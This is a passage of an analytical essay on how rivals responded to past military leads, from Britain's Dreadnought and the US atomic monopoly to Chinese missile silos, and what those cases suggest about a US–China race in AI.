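Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, wanted the world to notice this speed. Ross suggests in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that Fisher may have hoped to stun Britain's rivals into hesitating over their own ships. Germany could certainly see that a new battleship was coming, because the British government had announced it in its published naval budget in March 1905, and King Edward VII launched it in public.

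At first the plan seemed to work. Fisher told the king that the new ship had paralysed Germany, which had not begun a battleship or large cruiser for eighteen months. The new type was too big for the canal between Germany's Baltic and North Sea bases, and Fisher estimated that enlarging the canal and harbours would cost £12.5 million. Germany began its first ships of this type in June 1907, 20 months after Britain began *Dreadnought*. By then Britain had begun eight, including battlecruisers, which had similar guns but more speed and thinner armour. Germany completed its first, *Nassau*, in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. *Nassau* still had piston engines and needed twelve heavy guns to fire eight to one side.

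### How Britain let its lead shrink

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, shared a common belief that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent's had an even chance of winning. He hoped a fleet that size would force Britain to accept Germany as a world power. Laws of 1898 and 1900 had already committed Germany to building 38 battleships. In February 1908, the Reichstag passed another law raising the building rate from three large ships a year to four until 1911, and raising the planned total to 58.

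Britain was slowing its shipbuilding at the time. The Liberals, who had won the election of 1906, wanted money for old-age pensions. Britain was also so far ahead that even Fisher didn't think he could justify starting more than two large ships in 1908. By the end of that year, Britain had ten ships of the new type built or under construction and Germany had nine, though Britain had finished four of its ships and Germany had finished none.

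Sondhaus lists the ships that each country built under each year's budget:

| Budget year | British ships | German ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–7 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907–8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–9 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 10 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 5 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |

The jump from two British ships to ten came from the naval scare of 1909. In late 1908, the Admiralty learned that German shipyards had received orders for two ships months ahead of schedule and were already collecting materials for them. It had expected Germany to have 13 ships of the new type by the spring of 1912. It now forecast 17 and thought 21 possible, while Britain would have 18. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the reports were accurate and that Tirpitz admitted to the early orders. But the Admiralty wrongly concluded that ships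 begun early would be finished early. Its head of intelligence thought Germany could complete such ships in little more than two years, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months. By Sondhaus's dates, Germany had completed only nine by the end of April 1912, and Britain 16.

Opposition supporters shouted "we want eight, and we won't wait". The cabinet, split between four ships and six, agreed on four at once and four more if German building made them necessary. In July it asked for all eight, partly because Italy and Austria-Hungary had begun to build dreadnoughts. Australia and New Zealand each paid for another. The chancellor, David Lloyd George, raised taxes on the rich in his budget to pay for both ships and pensions. The House of Lords rejected the budget, which set off a constitutional crisis.

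Germany couldn't keep up. Its chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, also tried to raise taxes, but the Reichstag refused and he resigned. As early as May 1909, Tirpitz came close to admitting to a colleague that Germany had lost the race, though he kept building warships.

### What Britain got from staying ahead

When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 ships of the new type in service and Germany had 17. With those under construction, the totals were 45 and 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). By either count, Britain had about 1.7 times as many. It never lost its lead, and during the war its fleet blockaded Germany and kept the German battleships in port most of the time.

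That lead kept Britain safe at sea but gave it nothing close to domination. Britain couldn't make Germany stop building and had to outbuild it year after year. Sondhaus believes that Britain's determination to win the race made war inevitable, but the encyclopedia's author, the historian Dirk Bönker, argues that the race poisoned relations without causing the decision for war. Bönker's view seems more plausible, because the outcome of the race was clear years before 1914 and the crisis that led to war began in the Balkans.

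Germany's naval programme also hurt it diplomatically. Britain reached an understanding with France in 1904 and another with Russia in 1907. Both settled colonial disputes, so fear of the German fleet was not their only cause. It also helped that Britain had less to fear from its new partners at sea. British naval intelligence had a low opinion of both fleets, according to *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906*, and Japan destroyed much of Russia's in 1904 and 1905.

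The German fleet made it much harder for Britain to leave these partnerships. In 1908, the Kaiser rejected a suggestion to build more slowly, even to stop Britain from moving closer to France. By the end of 1909, the two sides were close on numbers. Tirpitz would accept fifteen British ships for every ten German ones, and the Admiralty wanted sixteen. But Germany's new chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also wanted each country to promise to stay neutral if the other was attacked. Britain refused, because this would have undermined its understandings with France and Russia. In 1912, Britain began moving battleships from the Mediterranean to the North Sea, while France concentrated its own in the Mediterranean.

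Britain was the leader, but it also balanced, arming and drawing closer to other powers because a weaker state was gaining on it. Balancing theory, however, mostly predicts how states will respond to the strongest one.

### Were such ships coming anyway?

If Britain had waited, another country would probably have built the first all-big-gun battleship. An Italian designer, Vittorio Cuniberti, published a plan for one in 1903, and an American naval officer proposed another the same year. Japan began a battleship in May 1905 that it meant to arm entirely with 12-inch guns, but it couldn't get enough of them. The United States began two all-big-gun ships in December 1906 and finished them in early 1910. In March 1905, seven months before work started on *Dreadnought*, the Kaiser approved a German design with only big guns as its main armament.

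Ross discusses a counterargument by the historian John Brooks, who asks whether *Dreadnought* was a blunder. The British navy had traditionally let other countries innovate and then outbuilt them. It had a huge lead in older battleships, which *Dreadnought* made obsolete. Brooks thinks the navy could have delayed the race by improving the old type once more. Ross answers that Fisher never meant to start a battleship race. Fisher saw *Dreadnought* partly as a way to test technology for the battlecruisers he hoped would replace battleships. With battlecruisers on order, Ross sees no point in building more slow ships. Herwig, in *New Course*, thinks Fisher's ships and reforms "effectively blunted" the German challenge.

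*Dreadnought* can't have caused the naval race, because Germany had been building against Britain since 1898. It delayed German construction by a year or more, then gave Tirpitz a fresh start in which Britain's older battleships counted for much less. But that fresh start would probably have come by 1910 whatever Britain did, and Britain was better off starting with eight ships already begun.

Brooks's worry does apply to a leader whose advantage comes from what it already owns. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. If an American company found a way to build equally good models with a tenth of the chips, using it openly could help China more than the United States. Whether to hold it back would depend on how soon someone else was likely to find the method.

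### The Soviet bomb before and after Hiroshima

The Soviet Union started work on an atomic bomb before anyone had built one. Its spies reported on British and American research from 1941, and in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov, who suspected that the Western Allies had a secret programme, urged Stalin to start one too. Stalin approved only a small project during the war. In the spring of 1944, its main laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff, while the American project employed more than a hundred thousand people.

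On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin expanded the Soviet atomic project by setting up a special committee to get a bomb as soon as possible. He put it under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the NKVD, which ran the Soviet police and prison camps. The CIA later estimated that the project employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people by 1950, many of them prisoners. The project started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

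The Soviet Union knew far more about the American bomb than followers usually know about a leader's technology. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, separately gave Soviet intelligence detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb used on Nagasaki. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, and within a week the American government published an account of the project that described the main ways of making the explosive material but left out the bomb's design.

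The first Soviet bomb was roughly a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Soviet scientists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but they used the American design first because they knew it would work. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. On that estimate, spying shortened the American monopoly by two or three years.

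A shortage of uranium, which stolen designs couldn't relieve, largely set the pace of the Soviet project. By the Soviets' own account, the uranium their teams seized at the end of the war in Europe saved about a year. Similarly, a state that stole an AI model today would still need the chips to run it.

### Why American analysts expected the bomb in 1953

The United States and Britain tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands by buying up high-grade ore from other countries and restricting exports of equipment for processing it. The Soviet Union often had to use ore with only 1% or 2% uranium. American analysts thought this shortage would cancel out any help from spies or captured German scientists, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). In 1948, the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet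 bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. It projected a maximum of 20 Soviet bombs by 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950.

The analysts had good evidence that the estimate was wrong. A chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a factory there was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium this pure is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and the monthly shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium. Shipping papers showed some of the calcium going to a known uranium plant near Moscow. But the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which showed too little uranium for a programme of that size.

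The American project was a very accurate timetable for the Soviet one when applied from the right date, although Steury also blames the analysts for using it. The Americans took about 31 and a half months to get from their first reactor to their first bomb. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, and 31 and a half months from then is August 1949, the month of the Soviet test. In June 1947, the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had just reached the reactor stage, so they calculated that it couldn't have a bomb before January 1950. They made a much larger error when they moved the most probable date to 1953 because of the supposed uranium shortage.

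CIA analysts kept to their estimate even after the Soviet test. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2019) describes a report of unusual radioactivity over the North Pacific, which the CIA's director gave President Truman on 9 September 1949. The report listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause. Eleven days later, CIA analysts repeated in a paper that mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb (Burr, 2019). Truman announced the test three days after that.

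The United States had expected its atomic monopoly to last about eight years, but it lasted four. Any plan to use the monopoly in the last few of those eight years would have come too late.

### What the monopoly was worth

The United States' technical lead in atomic weapons was longest when the military advantage it provided was still small. In 1945, one aircraft could destroy a city, but the United States had very few bombs. It had nine in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in 1948. Each took a team of 39 people more than two days to assemble, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. The stockpile reached about 170 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

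In May 1949, Harmon, Rice and colleagues gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff their *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, which assessed a war plan that called for atomic air attacks on seventy Soviet cities. They expected the attacks to kill or injure millions of people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. These officers doubted that the United States could win quickly, whereas Bostrom suggests that it may have been able to take over the world in these years.

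AI might narrow this gap between invention and use, because a company can copy a finished model in minutes, whereas each new bomb needed more plutonium or uranium. But chips and factories would still set limits.

The United States first tried to trade its atomic monopoly for lasting international control through the Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. The plan called for an international agency with the right to inspect any country. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the system was working.

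Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy their atomic weapons, then work out the controls. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its programme while America still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required America to disarm with no way to check what its rival was doing. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, which probably made agreement harder. In December, the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

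It is hard to see what offer would have worked. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was ten months old when Baruch presented the American plan, and Stalin had no reason to trust an agency in which the Soviet Union would usually be outvoted. But the Americans offered few concessions to test whether he would accept a deal.

They were just as reluctant to share with allies. In August 1946, Congress banned the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The British government decided in January 1947 to make its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Britain didn't fear an American attack, but it didn't want to depend on another country for such an important weapon.

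The monopoly did not deter Stalin from putting pressure on Western-held territory. In June 1948 he cut off road and rail access to West Berlin, which was surrounded by the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States sent about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain, the same type that had bombed Hiroshima, but these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. He may have held back from shooting down the transport planes because he feared the bomb, or equally because he feared any war with the United States, so Berlin is weak evidence about whether the bomb restrained him.

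The clearest benefit was that the United States could send its soldiers home even though the Soviet Union kept a much larger army in Europe. The US armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

### Why the leader did not attack

A monopolist's position can only weaken, so by 1949 the United States was in the same position as the declining state in Fearon's model. Some Americans favored preventive attacks. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a realistic America would allow only firm and trusted allies to make atomic weapons and would destroy the factories of any other country that tried. In 1950, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy Russia's five atomic bases in a week.

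Truman publicly rejected preventive war, and his advisers rejected it in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950. They thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, doubted that it would make the Soviet Union surrender, and expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe and Asia in response. Fisher had also failed to win support for a preventive attack in Britain. By his own account, he suggested to the king in about 1907 that the navy should seize the German fleet while it was still weak, and even a hint of the idea caused outrage.

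Moral objections clearly mattered, but the United States also had military reasons for restraint, so those years don't show what a government would do if it thought it could disarm its rival quickly and safely.

### The hydrogen bomb

Stalin wanted to keep his first test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up, according to *JOE-1* (2009). He didn't know that they could detect the fallout. His fear was justified, because in January 1950, four months after announcing the Soviet test, Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. As in Britain in 1909, the leader accelerated most sharply when it saw its rival gaining.

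The United States tested its first full hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. Nine months later, on 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. The American device was far more powerful, but it weighed more than sixty tons and no aircraft could carry it. The Soviet bomb was small enough for a bomber, but its design could not be made much more powerful. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of the American kind on 22 November 1955, a little over three years after the first American test. Both intervals were shorter than the one between the first American and Soviet atomic tests.

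For the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union no longer had to build everything from nothing, because it already had the reactors, the uranium plants and thousands of trained people. A group that included Andrei Sakharov had been working on hydrogen designs since 1948, before Truman decided to build the bomb, so the American programme can't have started the Soviet one. Some American scientists had advised Truman to hold back in the hope that Stalin would too. In his memoirs, Sakharov wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead anyway.

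This makes the atomic bomb the clearest case of counter-racing among the three weapons. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have built one eventually, but the American success turned the Soviet laboratory project into an urgent national priority within two weeks.

| Weapon | Leader's first | Rival's first | Interval | Rival's response | Effect of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought*-type battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 months | Built its own, then built faster | Delayed German ships at first; did not start the race |
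| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | Crash programme and espionage | Greatly hastened a small existing project |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 (partial) or November 1955 (equivalent) | 9 or 37 months | Continued its own work | Probably small, since work began in 1948 |

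## Have large military leads ever gone unanswered?

Germany answered *Dreadnought* and the Soviet Union answered the atomic bomb, but historians study these races partly because the rival answered. They have much less to write about when rivals quietly accept a lead. Suppose there had been 100 large military leads and rivals had answered 40 of them. If books covered 32 of those 40 but only 6 of the other 60, a reader would find 38 cases. Rivals would have responded in 84% of the cases the reader found, compared with 40% of all the leads.

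Any rule drawn from famous races has this selection problem. The best remedy is to count every lead in a given period, whether or not rivals responded.

### Five centuries of alliances

In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson report that the European great powers regularly balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe. In their data, which run from 1495 to 1999, the threshold was about a third of the great powers' combined military strength. Below it, coalitions against the strongest army were occasional at most.

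Levy and Thompson found a very different pattern at sea than on land. Their 2010 paper, *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, looked at the leading sea powers of the past five centuries, including the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The more the leading sea power dominated, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were. Other great powers allied with it more often than against it.

Levy and Thompson's explanation is that a large army can cross a border, take land and overthrow a government, while a navy mostly protects trade. A country that dominates trade wants customers more than territory in Europe. Other states may resent its trading terms, but they fear invasion more, and a strong sea power can help them against a threatening neighbour.

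The study counts alliances, so it misses internal balancing, such as Germany's naval buildup after 1898 and the Soviet atomic bomb. Its statistics could therefore show a sea power facing little opposition while Tirpitz was building battleships against it. The results suggest that a leader of this kind need not expect a grand alliance against it, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody will race.

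It is also unclear whether a country leading in AI would be more like one that dominates trade or one that masses an army. So far it is closer to the first, since American companies mainly sell access to their models. But a model that could disable another country's power grid or find its missile launchers would threaten that country's government directly, and Levy and Thompson's reasons for expecting little resistance would no longer apply.

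### Where balancing failed

Europe may be an unusual case. Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain European history, so more European history can't show that it works elsewhere. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, collected eight studies of other state systems, including the ancient Middle East, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, and the Americas before and after Columbus. In these systems, a single state repeatedly came to dominate the others. In a companion article the same year, Wohlforth and his co-authors concluded that more than 2,000 years of evidence did not support any theory that predicts a tendency towards balance.

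Qin's conquest of China is a clear example. In the fourth century BCE, China was divided among several large states, and the western state of Qin began reforms that strengthened its army and its control over its people. The other states allied against Qin more than once, but their alliances kept breaking up. Qin also undermined its rivals from within. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, it bribed a favourite of the king of Zhao, and the favourite got Zhao's best general dismissed and killed. Qin captured Zhao's capital soon afterwards and conquered its last rival in 221 BCE.

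Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why such resistance fails. Each threatened state would prefer that another do the fighting. A state may be unsure who the greatest threat is, or it may fear a weaker neighbour more than a stronger, distant power and so help the distant one. Some join the likely winner for a share of the gains. Copying the leader's reforms can be just as hard, because powerful people at home lose from them.

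These cases prove that a rising state can grow faster than the resistance to it, but not how often that happens. Conquering empires leave palaces, inscriptions and official histories, while a balance among small kingdoms may leave very little, so the ancient record could have the opposite selection problem and overrepresent successful conquest. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of this literature, Nexon thinks a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory might be salvageable. That seems about right. A large lead creates pressure to respond, but the response can come too late or not at all.

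None of the ancient states had nuclear weapons either. Qin could defeat its rivals one at a time without risking its own capital, which an American or Chinese government couldn't do today.

### What Moscow feared in the 1980s

Although the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, it still feared that the United States was escaping their deterrent effect. In 1970 the Americans began deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, so one missile could threaten several enemy silos if its warheads were accurate enough. The Soviet Union followed in 1974 but struggled with accuracy, according to *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025).

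The Soviet force was also poorly arranged to survive an attack. By American estimates for 1980, it had 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, most of them in fixed silos. The American figure was 24%, and half of American warheads were at sea. The US government thought as many as 650 Soviet land-based missiles would survive an American first strike. The real number in 1979 was about 300 of roughly 1,400, and it was likely to fall as more accurate American missiles arrived.

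Soviet submarines were less safe than Moscow hoped, because American microphones on the seabed could hear noisy ones from far away. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Green describe substantial American success in tracking both submarines and mobile missiles, and argue that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe. Their account of mobile missiles needs some caution, since *Negotiating Primacy* quotes American officials in the 1980s who admitted privately that they had "no ability to effectively target" the Soviet ones.

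In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield partly based in space. According to *Red Glare* (Long 2018), some Soviet calculations showed that by the mid-1990s Soviet retaliation would hit only about 100 American targets. A modestly effective shield could halve that number, and a very good one might cut it to fewer than ten. KGB head Yuri Andropov had already said in 1981 that the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without starting a war.

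The American missile shield never existed, and even ten nuclear explosions on American targets would have been a catastrophe. But Soviet planners worried about where a long competition would end. In 1967 a Soviet scientific committee had concluded that a national missile defence was technically impossible, and the Soviet Union doubted it could keep up if the Americans found a way to build one.

### What Moscow built, and what it gave up

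The Soviet Union responded mostly by protecting its own weapons, without trying to match every American one. From 1974, it put new missiles in much stronger silos. In 1985, it began to deploy the Topol, a truck-mounted missile. It made its submarines quieter and kept its missile submarines close to home, in waters its navy could guard. It also considered decoys, anti-satellite weapons, and exotic ways around a missile shield, such as missiles launched underwater.

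An earlier response had been to ask the leader to stop. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited both sides' missile defences, and *Red Glare* argues that Moscow wanted the treaty because it feared losing a race to build them. The United States accepted the limits, which shows that a leader will sometimes agree to limit an advantage it hasn't yet built.

The United States was less generous in the 1980s. In negotiations on START I, a treaty to reduce strategic weapons, the Soviet Union first demanded new limits on missile defence and a ban on long-range cruise missiles, another area of American strength, but got neither. It agreed to cut its heaviest missiles from 308 to 154, while the Americans remained free to make their submarine missiles more accurate. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but its counting rules were so loose that, by a Soviet estimate, the United States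 would be able to deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400. Moscow's main gain was permission to keep mobile missiles.

*Negotiating Primacy* treats this as a success for American pressure. Pressure surely explains some of it, but Mikhail Gorbachev also thought these advantages mattered very little. He told the Politburo in 1987 that the enemy wouldn't attack because it would suffer unacceptable retaliation, and that the country couldn't afford to count every rifle. By 1991 he also needed Western money. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses Soviet documents to show that the missile shield caused serious concern but wasn't decisive in advancing arms control. In an earlier discussion of the documents, Podvig (2013) concluded that the shield had seriously complicated the negotiations.

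It is also hard to tell which side was responding to the other. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as largely a reaction to the new Soviet missiles of the 1970s. Each government could sincerely believe it was catching up. A study that recorded only the Soviet response to American accuracy would miss this American reaction.

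### The quiet years after 1991

The American lead in conventional weapons became enormous when the Soviet Union collapsed. By the end of the 1990s, the United States accounted for roughly 80% of the world's spending on military research and development, according to the political scientist John Ikenberry. If large leads always provoked alliances and arms races, this one should have provoked them.

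Instead, many states moved closer to the United States. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999. Germany nearly halved its military spending as a share of its economy over the decade. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, complained about American power and said France wanted a world "composed of several poles, not just one". But France formed no alliance against the United States, and in 2009 it returned to NATO's military command.

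Some scholars used the term "soft balancing" for such complaints and for diplomatic attempts to obstruct American policy. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied that this was ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. Their objection is fair, because if every disagreement with a strong state counts as balancing, no lead could ever go unanswered.

Several explanations fit these years equally well. The United States was an ocean away and mostly wanted open markets, which is consistent with Levy and Thompson's argument. It was also so far ahead that competing may have looked pointless, the explanation Brooks and Wohlforth prefer. Its main potential rivals, Russia and China, had nuclear weapons and so did not need an equal army to survive.

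American restraint probably helped as well. Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* argues that the United States can keep its military lead only if it accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. The United States largely did so at the time, and supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. But China's growth paid for the forces that now challenge the American lead. Monteiro also expects the strategy to involve the United States in frequent wars, even if no major power balances against it.

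China soon began to respond to the American military lead. Its officers studied the Gulf War closely, and in 1993 its leaders told the army to prepare for local wars fought with high technology. Three years later, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during a crisis, and China could do little about them. By about 2010, China had a ballistic missile designed to hit carriers at sea. Its fleet still didn't match the American one, but the missile gave it a cheaper way to keep American ships at a distance.

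Russia was also slow to reveal its response. In 2000 Vladimir Putin warned that Russia might abandon other arms treaties if the United States left the missile defence treaty. The United States left it in 2002. In 2018 Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater nuclear weapon, both meant to evade missile defences. Long points out that a 1983 American intelligence assessment mentioned the possibility of such a cruise missile.

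### Stealth fighters and the limits of copying

Rivals may have been slow because modern weapons are very hard to copy. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue this in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), comparing Germany's response to *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. Germany could adapt its existing shipyards, guns and steelworks, and had a comparable ship in under three years. China had spies, stolen data and a huge industrial base but still struggled, especially with engines.

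Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are hard to copy because they are so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. With so many parts, small faults interact in ways that blueprints don't show. Engineers learn to fix these faults by working on earlier aircraft, and much of what they learn is never written down, so a rival that steals the drawings still lacks that knowledge.

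The argument explains delay better than it explains permanent superiority. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017. The United States stopped after 187 operational F-22s, but China has continued to build J-20s and now has more of them than the United States has F-22s. A rival can also reduce a weapon's value without copying it, for example by using non-stealthy missiles to destroy stealth fighters on the runway.

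AI models have so far been closer to *Dreadnought*, since Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones. The machines that make advanced chips are more like stealth fighters, and China has been trying to match them for years. If AI progress comes to depend mainly on chips, the F-22 will be the better guide. Using AI in a war might be harder to copy than either the models or the machines, because it requires an army to change how it trains, plans and gives orders.

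### Nuclear primacy and China's silos

In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, meaning the ability to destroy a rival's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. Russia had 58% fewer land-based intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union had in its last days, and 80% fewer missile submarines. China had only 18 missiles that could reach most of the United States, all at fixed sites.

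They modelled a surprise American attack on Russian forces at their normal peacetime level of readiness. For targets such as silos, the calculation depends on a standard formula:

chance of destruction = r × (1 − 0.5^((L/C)²))

Here r is the chance that the weapon works, L is the distance within which its explosion would destroy the target, and C is the distance from the target within which half of such weapons land. If L and C are equal, a weapon that works has a 50% chance of destroying a silo. Halving C raises this to 94%. An attacker would need about eight times the explosive power to get the same improvement without better accuracy, which is why accuracy worried Moscow so much.

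In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held when Lieber and Press assumed that American weapons were 20% less accurate, or only 70% reliable, or that Russian silos were 50% harder.

Those tests still assumed that the attack would come as a surprise, which was the most doubtful assumption. In a crisis, Russia would send submarines to sea and move its mobile missiles out of their garrisons, and the attacker would have to find them. A president would also have to trust a plan that nobody could rehearse. Peter Flory, a senior Pentagon official, denied that the United States was seeking such a capability. Lieber and Press had identified a real decline in Russia's ability to survive a surprise attack, but a good chance of success in a model falls far short of a usable monopoly.

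Their account of China is now badly out of date. The Pentagon put China's nuclear stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and in the low 600s at the end of 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Some of this increase may reflect better counting, because SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, had already estimated 320 warheads at the start of 2020. But China has also built about 320 new missile silos in its northern deserts, and independent researchers found them in commercial satellite images in 2021.

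Fixed silos are easy to find, but building many of them can help protect a missile force. Suppose that each American warhead has a 75% chance of destroying a silo, that four are aimed at each silo, and that failures are independent.

| Silos | Warheads needed | Chance that no silo survives |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 72 | 93% |
| 320 | 1,280 | 29% |

The larger attack would use roughly three-quarters of deployed U.S. strategic warheads and would probably still fail. China doesn't need to fill every silo, as long as the attacker can't tell which are empty.

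This fits the view that China is restoring its ability to retaliate. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan argued in 2023 that China was responding to a growing threat from American conventional as well as nuclear weapons. In 2024, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment put more weight on politics. He argued that Xi Jinping believes a larger arsenal will make the United States accept China's rise, even without a precise theory of how it would be used. Others think China wants to deter the United States from intervening if China attacks Taiwan.

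China was most vulnerable around 2006, but its arsenal grew fastest more than a decade later, which is hard to explain as a simple reaction to American capabilities. China did respond earlier with mobile missiles and submarines, which may have seemed enough until relations with Washington worsened. It was also much richer by 2020. American capabilities probably gave China a reason to expand, while the timing and size of the expansion depended on money and politics.

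### Why some leads drew a response and others did not

Long delays are common in the modern cases, but they don't all mean the same thing.

| American advantage | Rival | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-warhead missiles, 1970 | Soviet Union | Stronger silos, 1974; mobile missiles, 1985 | 4 and 15 years |
| Conventional precision weapons, 1991 | China | Missile for attacking carriers, about 2010 | About 19 years |
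| Missile defence without treaty limits, 2002 | Russia | Exotic nuclear weapons, unveiled 2018 | 16 years |

China and Russia were not working at full speed during these delays, and neither expected the United States to destroy it the following year. When Stalin saw the atomic bomb as an urgent danger, he ordered a crash programme within two weeks. The speed of a response seems to depend more on the threat to survival than on the size of the lead. A leader in AI might therefore have less time than these delays suggest, although even a two-year lead could be a large advantage in a rapid intelligence explosion.

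Distance reduces that threat, and an ocean has protected America's territory and made the country seem less threatening to others. Distance would do less to make an AI lead acceptable, because it doesn't make cyberattacks harder.

A rival's response depends partly on whether it can copy the leader. Germany was able to build its own dreadnoughts and did, while the Soviet Union couldn't match American cruise missiles or accuracy and made its missiles mobile instead. When a countermeasure is cheap, a lead can look unanswered to anyone who counts only similar weapons, even though the rival has already removed much of the lead's value. Countermeasures to an AI lead, such as a few more missile launchers or a command network with fewer outside connections, might be just as easy to overlook.

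The leader's behaviour is the hardest condition to judge. Supporters of American primacy believe that dominance can be stable, while those who favour restraint believe that seeking it provokes rivals to counterbalance (Defense Priorities, 2024). The 1990s don't settle this, because the United States was at once distant, commercially minded, far ahead, hard to copy and fairly accommodating, and nobody can tell from one case which of these kept other states from counterbalancing. An AI lead would not combine all these traits. American companies might be just as commercially minded, but their models might be much easier to copy and, in the wrong circumstances, much more frightening.

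## Can a rival see the lead, and when does showing it backfire?

Hiroshima showed the world that atomic bombs worked, but an AI company could make an equally important advance without anyone outside it knowing. How a race unfolds therefore depends partly on what each side can see. Rivals can't respond to a lead they don't know about, and they can also end up responding to one they only imagine.

### What outsiders can observe

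Hardware is the hardest part of an AI lead to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the largest AI data centres would be hard to put underground because of their size and the heat they give off. In RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race, Miles Brundage adds that only a few companies make advanced AI chips, which helps outsiders track where the chips go.

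| What outsiders can observe | What it tells them | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power use | Roughly how much computing power a site has | Whether the site is training new models or serving customers |
| Chip purchases | Roughly how large a programme could be | How many chips the country smuggles in or rents abroad |
| Released models | What the developer could do some months ago | What it has built since |
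| Published research | Which methods the developer is willing to share | Which methods it keeps secret |

None of this shows how well a company uses its hardware. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, as in the estimate Sytsma started from, the same chips can do about four times as much after a year, while the building looks the same in a satellite photograph.

Outsiders also can't see unreleased models, or how much AI speeds up research inside a laboratory. Anthropic let METR study that speed-up from the inside but redacted much of the evidence, so a foreign government would need spies to see it.

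### Is AI progress too hard to watch?

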